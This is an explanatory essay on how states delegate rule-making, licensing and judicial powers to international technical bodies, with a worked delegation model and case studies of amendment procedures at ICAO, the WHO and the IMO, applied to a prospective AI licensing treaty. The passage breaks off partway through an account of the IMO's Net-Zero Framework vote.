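# Delegating rule-making and judicial powers to international technical bodies, and what it implies for licensing AI

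## What states hand over, and to whom

An international technical body is a commission, council or secretariat that states set up for a field where good decisions require specialist knowledge. The International Civil Aviation Organization writes technical rules for air travel, the Codex Alimentarius Commission writes food standards, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit sites in member states. Many such bodies only advise or coordinate. Others can change rules that bind their members, decide who may carry on an activity, or find that a member has broken the rules. Within a country, those powers would belong to a legislature, a regulator or a court. They matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because draft treaties would create an international body to license AI computing power or AI models. A licence here is a permission that an operator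 must hold before it starts, and that the issuer can refuse, attach conditions to or revoke.

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, call this transfer international delegation. By their definition, it happens when at least two states give an international body the authority to decide something or to act. A mere promise between states falls outside the definition. In the UN convention on migrant workers, for instance, the first 71 articles set out what states promise to do, and delegation begins only in the later articles, which create a committee. The G7 summits also fall outside the definition, or very nearly, because the leaders may agree on something but have given the group no authority in advance. The definition also excludes a charity that publishes standards on its own initiative and a single government that hires a contractor.

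The definition also covers non-binding authority, so a committee that can only comment on states' reports counts. The legal scholar Edward Swaine uses a narrower definition, limited to authority to develop binding rules. The broader definition also includes bodies made up of the states themselves. The OPCW has a conference of all its members, which decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, a smaller executive council, and a secretariat of hired staff. Some scholars call a grant of authority to the first two "pooling" and reserve "delegation" for the third. The distinction makes little difference to a state that loses a vote, since the other members have overruled it as effectively as any official could.

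### Eight types of authority

Bradley and Kelley sort the things that states hand over into eight types.

| Type | What the body may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative | Create or amend treaties, or issue binding directives | Some amendments at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) take effect over objections if 85% of the voting power favours them |
| Regulatory | Make rules that implement, fill gaps in or interpret existing obligations | Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can adopt a binding interpretation of a trade agreement by a three-fourths vote |
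| Adjudicative | Decide a dispute | The International Court of Justice (ICJ) rules on disputes between states |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Check compliance and act on breaches | OPCW inspectors carry out on-site inspections |
| Agenda-setting | Control which proposals lawmakers consider | Only the European Commission can initiate EU legislation |
| Research and advice | Gather knowledge and make recommendations | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses existing research |
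| Policy implementation | Spend money and run programmes | The World Bank allocates funds to agreed projects |
| Redelegation | Pass authority on to someone else | The World Health Organization subcontracts work inside countries to charities and firms |

A single body often holds several types of authority. The UN Security Council, for example, arguably has both legislative and enforcement authority. Legislative authority is relatively rare, and bodies that hold it seldom pass it on.

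### Rules, licences and judgments

A body that licensed AI would need some mix of three powers, and the eight types map onto them unevenly.

Quasi-legislative power is the power to adopt or change general rules that bind states or firms without a new treaty. It covers the legislative type and the binding part of the regulatory type, though Bradley and Kelley admit that the border between the two is uncertain. Suppose a treaty obliges states to control "large" AI training runs (the computations that produce a model) and leaves a council to set the threshold. In setting it, the council fills a gap in the treaty. If the council later cuts the threshold by a factor of a thousand, it uses the same procedure to bring in firms that nobody had in mind when the treaty was signed.

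Quasi-judicial power is a non-court body's power to decide disputes, find violations or impose consequences in particular cases. It falls partly in the adjudicative row and partly under monitoring, because some monitors may declare that a state is in breach, while others may only collect and circulate information.

Licensing has no row of its own. The closest power is the authority to permit, which is a kind of legislative authority. For example, the Security Council can authorise a use of force that would otherwise be illegal. Licensing works similarly, since the body lifts a general ban case by case. But the Security Council addresses states, while a licence usually goes to an operator, often a firm. A licence also resembles a judgment because it applies a general rule to one applicant. The big difference is that an accused party can carry on as before until a tribunal acts, whereas a licence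 applicant has to wait.

A body can hold one of these powers without the others. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, grade delegation on two separate scales. The scale for settling disputes runs from pure political bargaining, through mediation and arbitration, to courts with general jurisdiction. The scale for making and carrying out rules runs from a forum for negotiations to binding regulations with central enforcement. The ICJ ranks high on the first scale but writes no regulations. Codex writes non-binding standards and settles no disputes. Yet a WTO agreement turns those standards into presumptive rules, so a state with stricter ones must produce scientific evidence of a risk. WTO judges ruled against the EU on this point in a dispute over hormones in beef.

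States have a reason to separate rule-making from judicial powers, since they may trust a body to apply a fixed rule but not to change it. Bradley and Kelley argue that a state loses the most control over its own decisions when a body can legislate without each state's ratification, or when its judgments take direct effect in national courts. A treaty can leave out whichever of these powers the parties fear more. But the two can never be fully separated. Whoever applies a rule to facts makes some new rules where the existing one has gaps, as Abbott and colleagues point out, and an agency that denies benefits to violators must first interpret the rule and judge the case. So even a licensing body with no formal power to legislate or judge will do some of both.

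### How a treaty binds a state, and how a later decision does

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the usual steps for joining a treaty. Negotiators first adopt a text, which does not yet bind any state. At a conference, adoption requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Representatives then sign. Signature alone can bind a state if the negotiators agreed to that. If the treaty requires ratification, signing only obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join.

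A state ratifies a treaty to consent internationally to be bound by it, usually by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. Many governments first need domestic approval, often from a legislature, under procedures that vary by constitution. The treaty enters into force on the date or condition it specifies or, if it specifies neither, once every negotiating state has consented. Each party must then perform it in good faith and may not use domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state that never joined has no obligations under the treaty unless it consents to them. Powers pass to an international body on the same timetable. Sarooshi (2003) notes in *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers* that the transfer happens only when a state ratifies the founding treaty.

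Domestic implementation matters a great deal for licensing because a treaty binds the state, while a firm normally answers to national law. A state that joined a licensing system would usually have to pass a statute forbidding its firms to operate without the licence. Some international decisions need no such statute. For example, judgments of the European Court of Justice have direct effect in the courts of EU members, whereas national courts do not typically enforce judgments of the International Court of Justice in that way. Bradley and Kelley count direct effect as a larger delegation, because the international body can then rely on the police, courts and bailiffs of each member state.

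Under the default in the United Nations convention, an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to accept it, so each state in effect has to consent again. But a treaty can provide otherwise, and this exception gives technical bodies their rule-making power. States can agree when they ratify a treaty that a later vote will change their obligations. The IMF's 85% rule works this way. So does the UN Charter, which two-thirds of the members can amend for everyone by vote and ratification, provided that they include the five permanent members of the Security Council. Where a body may amend a technical annex, the change may need no further ratification, in which case the state has consented only to the amendment procedure and not to the particular rule it produces.

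Delegation makes rule-making faster, but a parliament that approves a treaty may leave its country subject, ten years later, to a rule that no member of that parliament ever read.

The scope of that advance consent depends on the terms of the grant. Sarooshi notes that ratifying a founding treaty does not by itself settle whether a state must accept every exercise of the power, or whether it can take the power back. Drafters can also weaken the grant with an opt-out, which lets a single state reject a rule change for itself while the change still binds the others. But a state may grant more than the treaty lists. On the orthodox view, which the ICJ endorsed in 1996, an international organisation also has implied powers, which the treaty does not list but which the organisation needs to achieve its objectives.

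### Who is affected, and how they resist

States that consent to the same treaty clause can give up very different amounts of freedom of action. Bradley and Kelley compare the Dominican Republic with Iran. Both accepted the same restrictions in principle when they delegated to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the Dominican Republic had neither the means nor the wish to build nuclear weapons, so it gave up almost nothing. Similarly, a country without large data centres would presumably lose little by agreeing to license them.

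Firms apply for the licences but have no vote on the body. Some treaties let private parties bring a case to an international tribunal, and Abbott and colleagues wrote in 2000 that such access was growing. Local populations tend to be in the weakest position. Granting a licence affects people who live beside the mine or data centre, and refusing one affects people who make their living from the restricted activity. In most cases, both groups have to go through their own government or courts to challenge a decision.

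Resistance is any act by which an affected party blocks, escapes or weakens a body's decision. It can be ranked by how much of the body's authority the resister still accepts:

1. Formal objection. The party uses the channel that the treaty offers, or protests on the record, and stays in the system. In 1994 the committee that monitors the UN covenant on civil and political rights claimed the authority to decide whether the conditions that states attach to their consent are valid. Several states, including the United States, disputed the claim.
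2. Refusal to comply. The party remains a member and does not do what the decision requires. National courts can take part in this. In *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006) the US Supreme Court gave an ICJ decision only "respectful consideration", which is a polite way of not being bound by it.
3. Withholding money or appointments. In the 1990s the United States refused to pay its UN dues until the organisation reformed. At the WTO, opposition from member states has obstructed the appointment of judges to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes.
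4. Acting outside the body. Dissatisfied states take their business to another institution or found a rival one, a pattern that Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, call regime shifting in the first case and competitive regime creation in the second. African leaders who objected to the International Criminal Court, for example, proposed a criminal chamber in an African court.
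5. Withdrawal. The United States accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about consular relations in the late 1960s. Thirty years later the court began to use one clause of the underlying convention, on notice to arrested foreigners, to decide cases about American death-penalty procedure, and in 2005 the United States left the protocol that gave the court jurisdiction.

Leaving was easy in that last case because the protocol stood alone. It is much harder when membership is tied to other things a state wants, as the euro is to the rest of the EU. Firms and local populations can make similar moves. A firm can sue, ignore the licence requirement, or relocate to a state outside the treaty.

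The ranking does not predict how resistance will develop. *Backlash against International Courts* (Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch, 2018) criticises the common assumption that small disagreements escalate by degrees, and argues that resistance can also come suddenly. A higher number does not necessarily mean more damage. A small state's exit may change little, while one large contributor can cripple a budget without leaving. The same paper distinguishes pushback, in which states or others try to influence the direction of a court's rulings, from backlash, which brings major institutional reform or even the end of the court. The tribunal of the Southern African Development Community suffered backlash when member states suspended it after it ruled on land rights in Zimbabwe.

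Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch's *Special Issue* (2018) draws on five case studies of international courts, in which pushback was widespread but attacks aimed at diminishing or destroying a court's authority were very rare. Madsen et al. suspect that a lack of proper channels for disagreement contributes to the pushback. These findings may not apply to a body that sets technical limits or issues permits. Madsen et al. also warn that looking only at the cases where resistance succeeded gives a distorted picture of it, and this warning applies to such bodies too.

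### The order of a drafter's choices

The drafters of such a body must first decide how much discretion it gets, meaning the range of decisions it may take without going back to the states. This depends largely on wording. The Security Council's authority is so extensive partly because "threat to the peace" can cover so much. A vague term gives a body discretion only if the body has the authority to interpret it. If nobody has that authority, each state reads the term to suit itself. To limit the International Criminal Court's discretion, American negotiators pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" at its founding conference in 1998. Discretion also depends on voting rules, control of the budget and how easily states can leave. Political scientists have modelled the basic trade-off formally.

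After settling how much discretion the body will have, the drafter decides who may change the rules and by what vote, then who may refuse licences, and then how judgments will work, including what follows when the body finds a violation. The design must also fit the constitutions of the states that would join. Several European countries had to amend theirs as the EU took on more authority. Finally, the grant needs political consent, which it can fail to win even if it is lawful and well designed. If it fails, the drafter usually has to start again and offer the body less discretion.

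## Deciding how much discretion to grant

Political scientists usually analyse this choice with a model from economics, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more than the principal and wants something slightly different. When states create an international body, the states are the principals and the body is the agent. American scholars developed the model in the 1980s to study how Congress deals with regulatory agencies. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, later applied it to the courts, regulators and central banks of Western Europe and to EU institutions such as the European Commission.

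### What states gain and what they pay

Principals delegate for four common reasons. An agent can develop expertise that they lack. It can deal with particular problems as they come up, which makes rule-making faster. It can make a promise more credible, since a government that has handed over a decision cannot easily reverse it before an election. It can also take the blame for unpopular policies. Expertise and speed are the main reasons to delegate to a technical body. A conference of ministers that meets every few years will struggle to work out what a technical limit should be, and the limit may be out of date by the time they agree.

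When states delegate decisions to an international technical body, they have to accept some that they would not have made themselves. Thatcher and Stone Sweet call this agency loss. It does not require bad faith, because an agent can sincerely want to make what it sees as the best policy. Safety inspectors, for instance, may well want more safety than the governments that pay them. States can reduce the loss in advance by granting narrow powers, or later by monitoring the body and overruling it. But every restriction also removes some of the benefit of delegating. If states insist on approving each decision, they need the expertise themselves and decisions take longer.

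The conflict is sharpest where states delegate to make their promises credible. In *International Delegation and State Disaggregation*, Ginsburg argues that agency costs come with commitment. Other parties believe the promise because the government cannot control the body, but that also means the body may do things the government dislikes. He expects agency costs to be larger internationally than at home, because an international body answers to several principals and the chain from citizens to officials has at least one extra link. Leaving is easier, though, because a state can nearly always withdraw its consent from an international body, while a domestic agency soon acquires interest groups that will fight to keep it.

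### The zone of discretion

Thatcher and Stone Sweet define an agent's "zone of discretion" as the sum of the powers the principals grant, minus the sum of the controls they keep. A control is anything the principals can use to shape or annul the agent's decisions. Suppose two treaties each let a council set a limit on some dangerous activity. Under the first, the limit is final. Under the second, a third of the members can strike it down within 90 days, and the council must ask for its budget every year. Both treaties grant the same power, but the second council has a much smaller zone of discretion. Powers and controls have no common unit, so the formula serves as a reminder to read the clauses on vetoes, money and appointments alongside the clause that grants the power.

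The right mix of powers and controls depends on why states are delegating. Governments that want to tie their successors to a goal such as low inflation should grant wide powers and keep weak controls over individual decisions. If they want to choose among options as they learn more, they should keep strong controls. An AI licensing body might need weak controls over its licensing decisions, because a refusal to license a powerful member's leading firm is only credible if that member cannot reverse it. It might also need strong controls over its rules, because nobody can be confident today about what they should look like in five years.

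A control also has to be usable. Principals often disagree with each other, and a treaty may give one of them the power to annul decisions and another the power over staff or money. For the European Commission, member governments mostly control recruitment, supranational institutions mostly control the budget, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission on its own. But only the EU courts or a treaty revision can reverse the Commission's decisions enforcing competition law. So the same institution can have a small zone of discretion in one task and a large one in another.

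The political scientist Giandomenico Majone calls the bodies with the most discretion trustees. They hold broad, open-ended authority and typically govern the principals who created them, as the EU's Court of Justice does when it interprets the founding treaty. Thatcher and Stone Sweet admit that nobody has worked out exactly where an agent becomes a trustee. They also expect a body with little discretion to watch its principals closely and anticipate their reactions. If states never overrule a body, it is therefore hard to tell whether they have lost control of it or intimidated it into complete obedience.

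### Scoring a real grant

The political scientist Robert Brown built a metric to measure these features. It adds up eight indicators of a body's authority and autonomy, plus two for the size of its staff and budget. The table lists the eight, with his scores for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and the IMF as of about 2005.

| Indicator | What earns points | Maximum | IAEA | IMF |
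|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping the rules | From 1 for recommending rules to 4 for changing its own mandate alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Monitoring | 1 for each of four routine powers, such as choosing when to inspect, and up to 3 for special investigations | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Judging compliance | 1 each for verifying compliance, using outside information, and withholding information from members | 3 | 3 | 1 |
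| Enforcement | From 2 for denying membership benefits to 5 for coercing states by itself | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Staffing | Recruiting independently, without staff on loan from governments or members' approval | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Finance | Compulsory contributions, and income from other sources | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Management | More when a small share of members can change course through the board | 2 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
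| States' obligations | Starts at 4, minus 1 for each type of escape clause, plus up to 3 for duties to implement at home | 7 | 3 | 3 |

With staff and budget included, the IAEA averages 27.6 points for 1998 to 2007 and the IMF scores 27.5 for 2005, but their powers are very different. The IAEA gets its points for inspecting states and judging them. The IMF scores one out of seven on monitoring, because it relies mostly on what governments report, and makes up the difference with money. Its administrative budget alone earned it nearly five points in 2006. A drafter would learn more from the individual scores than from the total, particularly as Brown chose the weights himself and concedes that some are debatable.

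In the monitoring row, much can depend on the clause about who can start a special investigation. A body gets one point if only a member state can start one, two if the body itself can, and three if an outsider can. At the OPCW, only a member can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where it suspects a violation, and the organisation scores four out of seven.

Brown's scores also change over time. The IAEA scored 15.8 in 1958 and 19.6 in 1970, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new duties. Part of the later rise followed the discovery in 1991 that IAEA inspectors had missed a covert nuclear programme in Iraq. Member states responded by giving the agency more authority. A grant of authority that looks too small at the founding can grow, although in this case it took a serious failure.

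### A worked example

A small model shows why a state might accept limited discretion but refuse unlimited discretion. Suppose a treaty must set one number, the strictness of a technical limit. The state's ideal number, x, depends on circumstances and is equally likely to fall anywhere between -10 and 10. Only the technical body can observe x, and it always prefers a stricter rule, x + 4. The state's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and its ideal, so an error of 4 produces a loss of 16 and an error of 8 produces a loss of 64.

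A treaty that grants no discretion writes the number into the text. The state must choose that number without seeing x, so its best choice is the midpoint, 0. Its expected loss is then the average of x² over the range, which is 100/3, or about 33.3.

With full discretion, the body sets x + 4 every time, so the loss is always 16. This more than halves the state's expected loss, even though the state never gets the rule it wants.

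Now suppose the body can choose any rule up to a cap of 6. When x is 2 or less, which happens 60% of the time, the cap makes no difference and the loss is 16. When x is above 2, the body would choose a rule above 6, but the cap limits it to 6. The state's loss is then (6 - x)², which averages 5.3 as x runs from 2 to 10. The expected loss is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 5.3, or 11.7.

| Grant | Rule and loss if x = -3 | Rule and loss if x = 6 | Rule and loss if x = 10 | Expected loss |
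|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule of 0 | 0, loss 9 | 0, loss 36 | 0, loss 100 | 33.3 |
| Full discretion | 1, loss 16 | 10, loss 16 | 14, loss 16 | 16 |
| Discretion capped at 6 | 1, loss 16 | 6, loss 0 | 6, loss 16 | 11.7 |

Finally, suppose the state expects a loss of 14 if it stays outside the treaty. It will join under the capped grant but refuse both the open grant and the fixed rule, which is the worst of the three. A drafter who removed all discretion to reassure this state would cause it to stay out.

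A cap works without honest reports because it only restricts what the body can do. The state knows the body's bias, but if it asked the body to report x and then set the rule itself, the body would anticipate this and exaggerate, and the state would have no way to check.

If x runs from -a to a and the body's bias is b (no larger than a), the best cap is a - b and the expected loss under it is b² - 2b³/(3a). With a bias of 2 in the original range, the cap rises to 8 and the loss falls to 3.5. With a bias of 8, the cap drops to 2 and the loss is 29.9, hardly better than under a fixed rule. When the bias reaches 10, the state gains nothing by granting discretion. Greater uncertainty about circumstances raises the best cap. If x can lie anywhere from -20 to 20 and the bias is still 4, the best cap is 16, and the expected loss under a fixed rule is 133.3. A state should therefore grant more discretion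 when it knows less about the circumstances and when it disagrees less with the body.

This kind of model goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström. Later researchers on optimal delegation developed it, partly by studying when a simple cap is the best available restriction. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the bias of a real treaty body on such a scale.

### What the example leaves out

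The example has one state, but a treaty has many. A second state whose ideal rule is x + 4, exactly what the body prefers, would lose nothing under an open grant but would lose 8.5 under the cap that brings in the first state. No single cap is best for both. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* presents a formal model in which several states delegate only if their preferences are fairly close and they are fairly sure of one another's preferences. One reason is that states misrepresent their preferences to pull the common policy towards their own favourite outcome. Uncertainty about the facts therefore favours delegation, but uncertainty about other members' preferences works against it.

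The body's preferences can also change after the state has joined. Suppose new leadership or a shift in the council's majority doubles the body's bias to 8, while the cap stays at 6. The state's expected loss rises from 11.7 to 35.2. It would have done better with the fixed rule it originally refused, and much better outside the treaty. A cap that suits the founding years may give a state little protection later. This is an argument for review dates and for controls that do not depend on predicting the body's views.

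Expected loss is least suitable as a guide when decisions cannot be undone, because it is an average, and averaging makes sense when a good decision next year can offset a bad one this year. A regulator that wrongly refuses a permit can grant it later, but it cannot recall a pollutant that has spread or an AI model that a developer has published for anyone to download. The cap does not help a state that cares about the worst case, since the largest possible loss is 16 with or without it. It also binds when circumstances call for the strictest rules. At x = 10, the state wants a rule of 10, but the body has to stop at 6. In the model, that is no worse than a rule of 14, because excessive laxity and excessive strictness are treated alike. If laxity is the more dangerous error, the state should accept a higher cap than the formula recommends.

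### How much states have granted in practice

The model predicts that wary states will agree to limited grants and avoid open ones. Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, found roughly that pattern. They wrote against American critics who saw international bodies as a growing threat to national sovereignty. They took the examples that worried those critics most and asked how much power each body really had. They used Bradley and Kelley's definition of delegation, under which, they noted, a state that attends the Olympics has delegated the allocation of medals. They chose such a broad definition so that nobody could accuse them of defining the problem away.

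They found that international bodies have almost no real power to legislate. The IMF's 85% rule for amending its articles has exceptions: changes to the right to withdraw need every member's acceptance, and changes to a member's financial quota need that member's consent. They thought the rest of the IMF's articles read "like the charter of a country club". The WTO's agreement allows majority votes, but in practice its members decide by consensus. Treaties that let a body update technical annexes usually let members opt out of the updates.

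Guzman and Landsidle found a few real grants of power to international bodies. The IAEA's board can vote by majority to change the lists of activities and equipment that states must report under a model inspection agreement. They call this a non-trivial delegation and defend it, because a consensus rule would work badly against a state that wants a nuclear weapon. But a national security exception lets a state escape any change that matters. The OPCW's power to order challenge inspections is also real, though no state had asked for one by 2003. They found more substantial delegation to courts, most of all to the European Court of Human Rights.

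Several of Guzman and Landsidle's examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they involve powers that nobody has used. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, but up to 2008 they had made every such adjustment by consensus. Guzman and Landsidle take this as a sign that the voting rule does little harm to sovereignty. But a minority that knows it would lose a vote has a good reason to join the consensus, so the rule may have mattered a great deal even though nobody invoked it.

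Their approach also depends on which examples critics happened to raise. *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos 2008) avoids that problem by using a random sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, the official register of treaties. It found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something. Dispute resolution was the most common function, and states often gave it to an existing court or arbitration tribunal.

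The more detailed numbers mostly support the "myth" thesis, despite the apparent contradiction. Guzman and Landsidle report that none of the nearly 100 agreements in her sample gave an outside body authority to make rules beyond those in the treaty. Seven allowed the member states to do so collectively, and some of those may require unanimity. Guzman and Landsidle also complain that her count treats all delegated decisions alike, so a committee that picks the due date for national reports may count as much as one that decides something important.

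A count of zero in a simple random sample of 100 treaties is compatible with a true share of up to about 3%. Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, puts the number of agreements registered with the United Nations at over 50,000, so even 1% would mean 500 treaties. Counting treaties also gives the UN Charter the same weight as a minor deal between two neighbours. The sample is therefore good evidence that such grants are unusual, but much weaker evidence of how much power they carry.

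Her larger project draws agreements at random from economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders records the problem that the states faced, and a separate group answers more than 500 questions about the treaty's design, which makes it harder for a coder to infer the problem from the solution. In the 2008 data, delegation to outside bodies became more common as the number and diversity of the parties grew. This seems to conflict with the formal model in which only like-minded states delegate, but the data and the model may concern different kinds of delegation. Most of the delegation in the data is dispute resolution, and states that distrust one another have an obvious use for a neutral judge, though they may still refuse to let anyone write new rules for them.

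### Influence that the counts miss

The main reply to these findings is that a body can have great influence without any clause that grants it. In Brown's account of the IMF, the founding articles gave the staff no authority to judge how member states had behaved. The staff acquired something close to it by attaching conditions to loans and stopping payments when a government failed to meet them. By the 1980s the negotiations had become so complex that the member states' representatives almost never amended what the staff proposed. A researcher coding only the original articles would have missed this influence.

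Koremenos (2011) argues that states also sometimes leave important provisions out of a treaty by design and handle the matter informally. Her example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no provisions on punishment, although the International Coffee Agreements, on a subject no more important, spelled theirs out in great detail.

Guzman and Landsidle accept that informal influence exists but do not count it as a loss of sovereignty. They discuss a 1998 International Labour Organization declaration that every member must respect certain basic labour rights, even if it never ratified the conventions on them. They argue that the declaration either repeats what the organisation's constitution already requires or has no legal effect, though they concede that it may have political consequences. This is a fair answer to concerns about legal authority, but it would not reassure a government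 that has to change its labour policy anyway.

Informal practice can also leave a body with less power than its text grants. In the early 1950s, states that wanted an IMF loan sought approval from the United States before they approached the Fund. So the counts overstate some bodies' power and understate others', and there is no good estimate of which error is larger. The problem is probably smaller for a licensing body than for an adviser or a lender, because a refusal is hard to overlook. A licensing body's informal power would lie in the guidance its staff issue and in what they tell applicants before a formal decision.

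The record also cannot show that narrow grants are best, because it includes only treaties that states were willing to sign. Guzman and Landsidle find it a mystery that states delegate so little when war, disease and nuclear proliferation seem to demand collective decisions. One explanation, from the worked example, is that states expect the bodies to disagree with them. States may overestimate that disagreement. They may also worry that a grant will be hard to take back, although Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022), in *Reversing delegation?*, study how elected officials have challenged unelected institutions and sometimes tried to take back delegated powers.

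The largest exceptions arose in unusual conditions. European states built the EU after a world war, and no other group of states has copied it. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, so the states with the most to lose delegated very little. An AI licensing treaty would need to include the states with the most computing power, and they would probably ask for similar protection in the voting rules.

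## Choosing who may change the rules

Technical rules go out of date, so a treaty's drafters must decide who may update them and how much a reluctant state must do to avoid an update. The options range from requiring every state to ratify every change to letting a majority bind all states. Individual opt-outs and tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline, fall in between. Procedures further down the table give the body roughly increasing discretion, though real treaties mix them.

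| Procedure | Vote to adopt a change | What happens next | Where states use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification of each change | Two-thirds of the parties voting | No effect until two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, accept. No deadline | Articles of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships |
| Opt-out | Simple majority of the World Health Assembly | Each state has 10 months to reject the change for itself. It takes effect after 12 | International Health Regulations |
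| Opt-out plus a collective veto | Two-thirds of the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A majority of all members can annul the change within three months or longer. A single state can declare that its own rules differ | Annexes on civil aviation |
| Tacit acceptance | Two-thirds of the parties voting | Takes effect after at least 16 months, unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the tonnage, object | Annexes of MARPOL |
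| Binding majority vote | Two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of developing and a majority of developed countries | Binds every party after six months, with no opt-out | Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol |

### Ratification and opt-outs

Ratification gives states the most control, since a legislature can read each new rule before it binds the country. It is also slow, because a state that does nothing counts as refusing. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted a series of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, but none entered into force because too few states got round to accepting them. MARPOL still requires this kind of acceptance for changes to its basic articles and for any new annex. Annex VI, on air pollution, dates from 1997 and came into force in 2005.

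ICAO's members agreed on a faster method in 1944. ICAO's council, a few dozen states elected by the full membership, adopts the annexes that set standards for matters such as pilot licences and airworthiness. The council also judges disputes between members. A majority of the members could annul a new standard, but they seem never to have done so. Far more often, a government that finds a standard impracticable opts out by notifying ICAO of the difference, and for a new standard it has 60 days to do so.

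Governments' ability to opt out is limited. Other countries have to recognise a pilot's licence or an aircraft's certificate only if it meets the minimum standards, so they may turn away the airlines of a government that departs from them. Over the high seas, where no government has its own airspace, ICAO's rules of the air apply without exceptions. The procedure suits aviation because most states want their aircraft to land in other countries, so they have reason to comply.

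The World Health Organization (WHO) gives states a simpler way to opt out of rule changes. Its assembly can amend the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks, by a simple majority, though in practice it looks for consensus. Each state then has ten months to reject the change or enter a reservation, and a state that does neither is taken to have consented. The assembly shortened this deadline from 18 months in 2022, but Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that amendment and so kept the longer deadline.

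In June 2024 the assembly adopted a larger set of amendments, which included a new level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, complained that the wording was vague and broad, and that the amendments would bind the country even though it was leaving the WHO. The amendments took effect for most other states two months later. The best argument for an opt-out is that the American refusal did not delay the others, but the state that opts out may be the one whose cooperation matters most.

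### Tacit acceptance and binding votes

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted tacit acceptance in the 1970s, after its experience with amendments that nobody ratified. South Africa reprints MARPOL's amendment article in a schedule to its *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986). For a change to an annex, the steps are:

1. The IMO circulates the proposal at least six months before the responsible committee considers it.
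2. The committee adopts it by two-thirds of the parties present and voting.
3. A period of at least ten months begins, in which parties can object. The amendment fails if at least one-third of them do so, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least 50% of the world's gross tonnage. Either is enough.
4. If neither happens, the amendment enters into force six months later.

The committee usually applies these thresholds without controversy. In a routine resolution on fuel-consumption data, for example, the IMO set 1 September 2017 as the date on which the change would count as accepted unless those objections were made. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, calls having a known date crucial because companies can see when a new rule will apply to them.

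A single state can also opt out of a MARPOL amendment, or declare that the amendment will not bind it without its express approval. But its ships would presumably still have to follow the new rule in the ports of states that have accepted it. The treaty requires parties to treat the ships of non-parties no more favourably than their own, and a state that declines an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment.

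The Montreal Protocol goes furthest, because when its parties tighten the limits on listed chemicals, the change binds even those that voted against it. The parties usually decide by consensus. If they can't reach one, they vote, and a cut requires majorities among both developing and developed countries, so neither group can impose it on the other.

The protocol restricts this power to numbers. To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment that each state ratifies. The 2016 amendment adding hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants, entered into force in a little over two years, so ratification is not always slow. A 1990 amendment created the fund that pays for developing countries' compliance. Other decisions of the parties carry less legal weight, and a US court has declined to enforce one kind. An AI treaty could similarly let a council move a computing threshold that the treaty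 already contains, but require ratification for any new category of restricted activity.

### A carbon price for ships

The IMO's procedure had worked for about 50 years when its members tried to use it for a much bigger plan, the Net-Zero Framework. The plan was to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, which account for over 85% of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews (2026). The framework would have limited the emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel and tightened that limit every year from 2028 to 2035.

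There were two emissions limits, one stricter than the other. A ship that exceeded either would have to buy "remedial units", at $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. Ship & Bunker's *Countries That Backed NZF Delay Re-Engage in IMO Working Group Talks* (2026) gives an estimate of $10-12 billion a year in revenue. No UN agency had charged an industry for its emissions before.

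In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft, with 63 states in favour. The text was then circulated ahead of a second vote, on formal adoption, in October. According to *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*, from the engine makers' association CIMAC, 103 states took part in the April vote, so 40 either opposed the draft or abstained. The United States stayed away. BIMCO later called the support "less than impressive".

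Even so, most observers expected the October vote to be a formality, according to WTOP News' *Nations preserve a plan to adopt a global fee on shipping emissions* (2026). Then the United States began to campaign against the measure. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that it threatened tariffs and port charges. The day before the vote, President Trump denounced "this Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and the bureaucracy that would spend the money.

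Opponents also attacked the procedure. When the committee adopts an annex amendment, MARPOL allows it to require explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, together representing half of the world's tonnage, as in the top row of the table. The United States and Saudi Arabia proposed doing this, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*.

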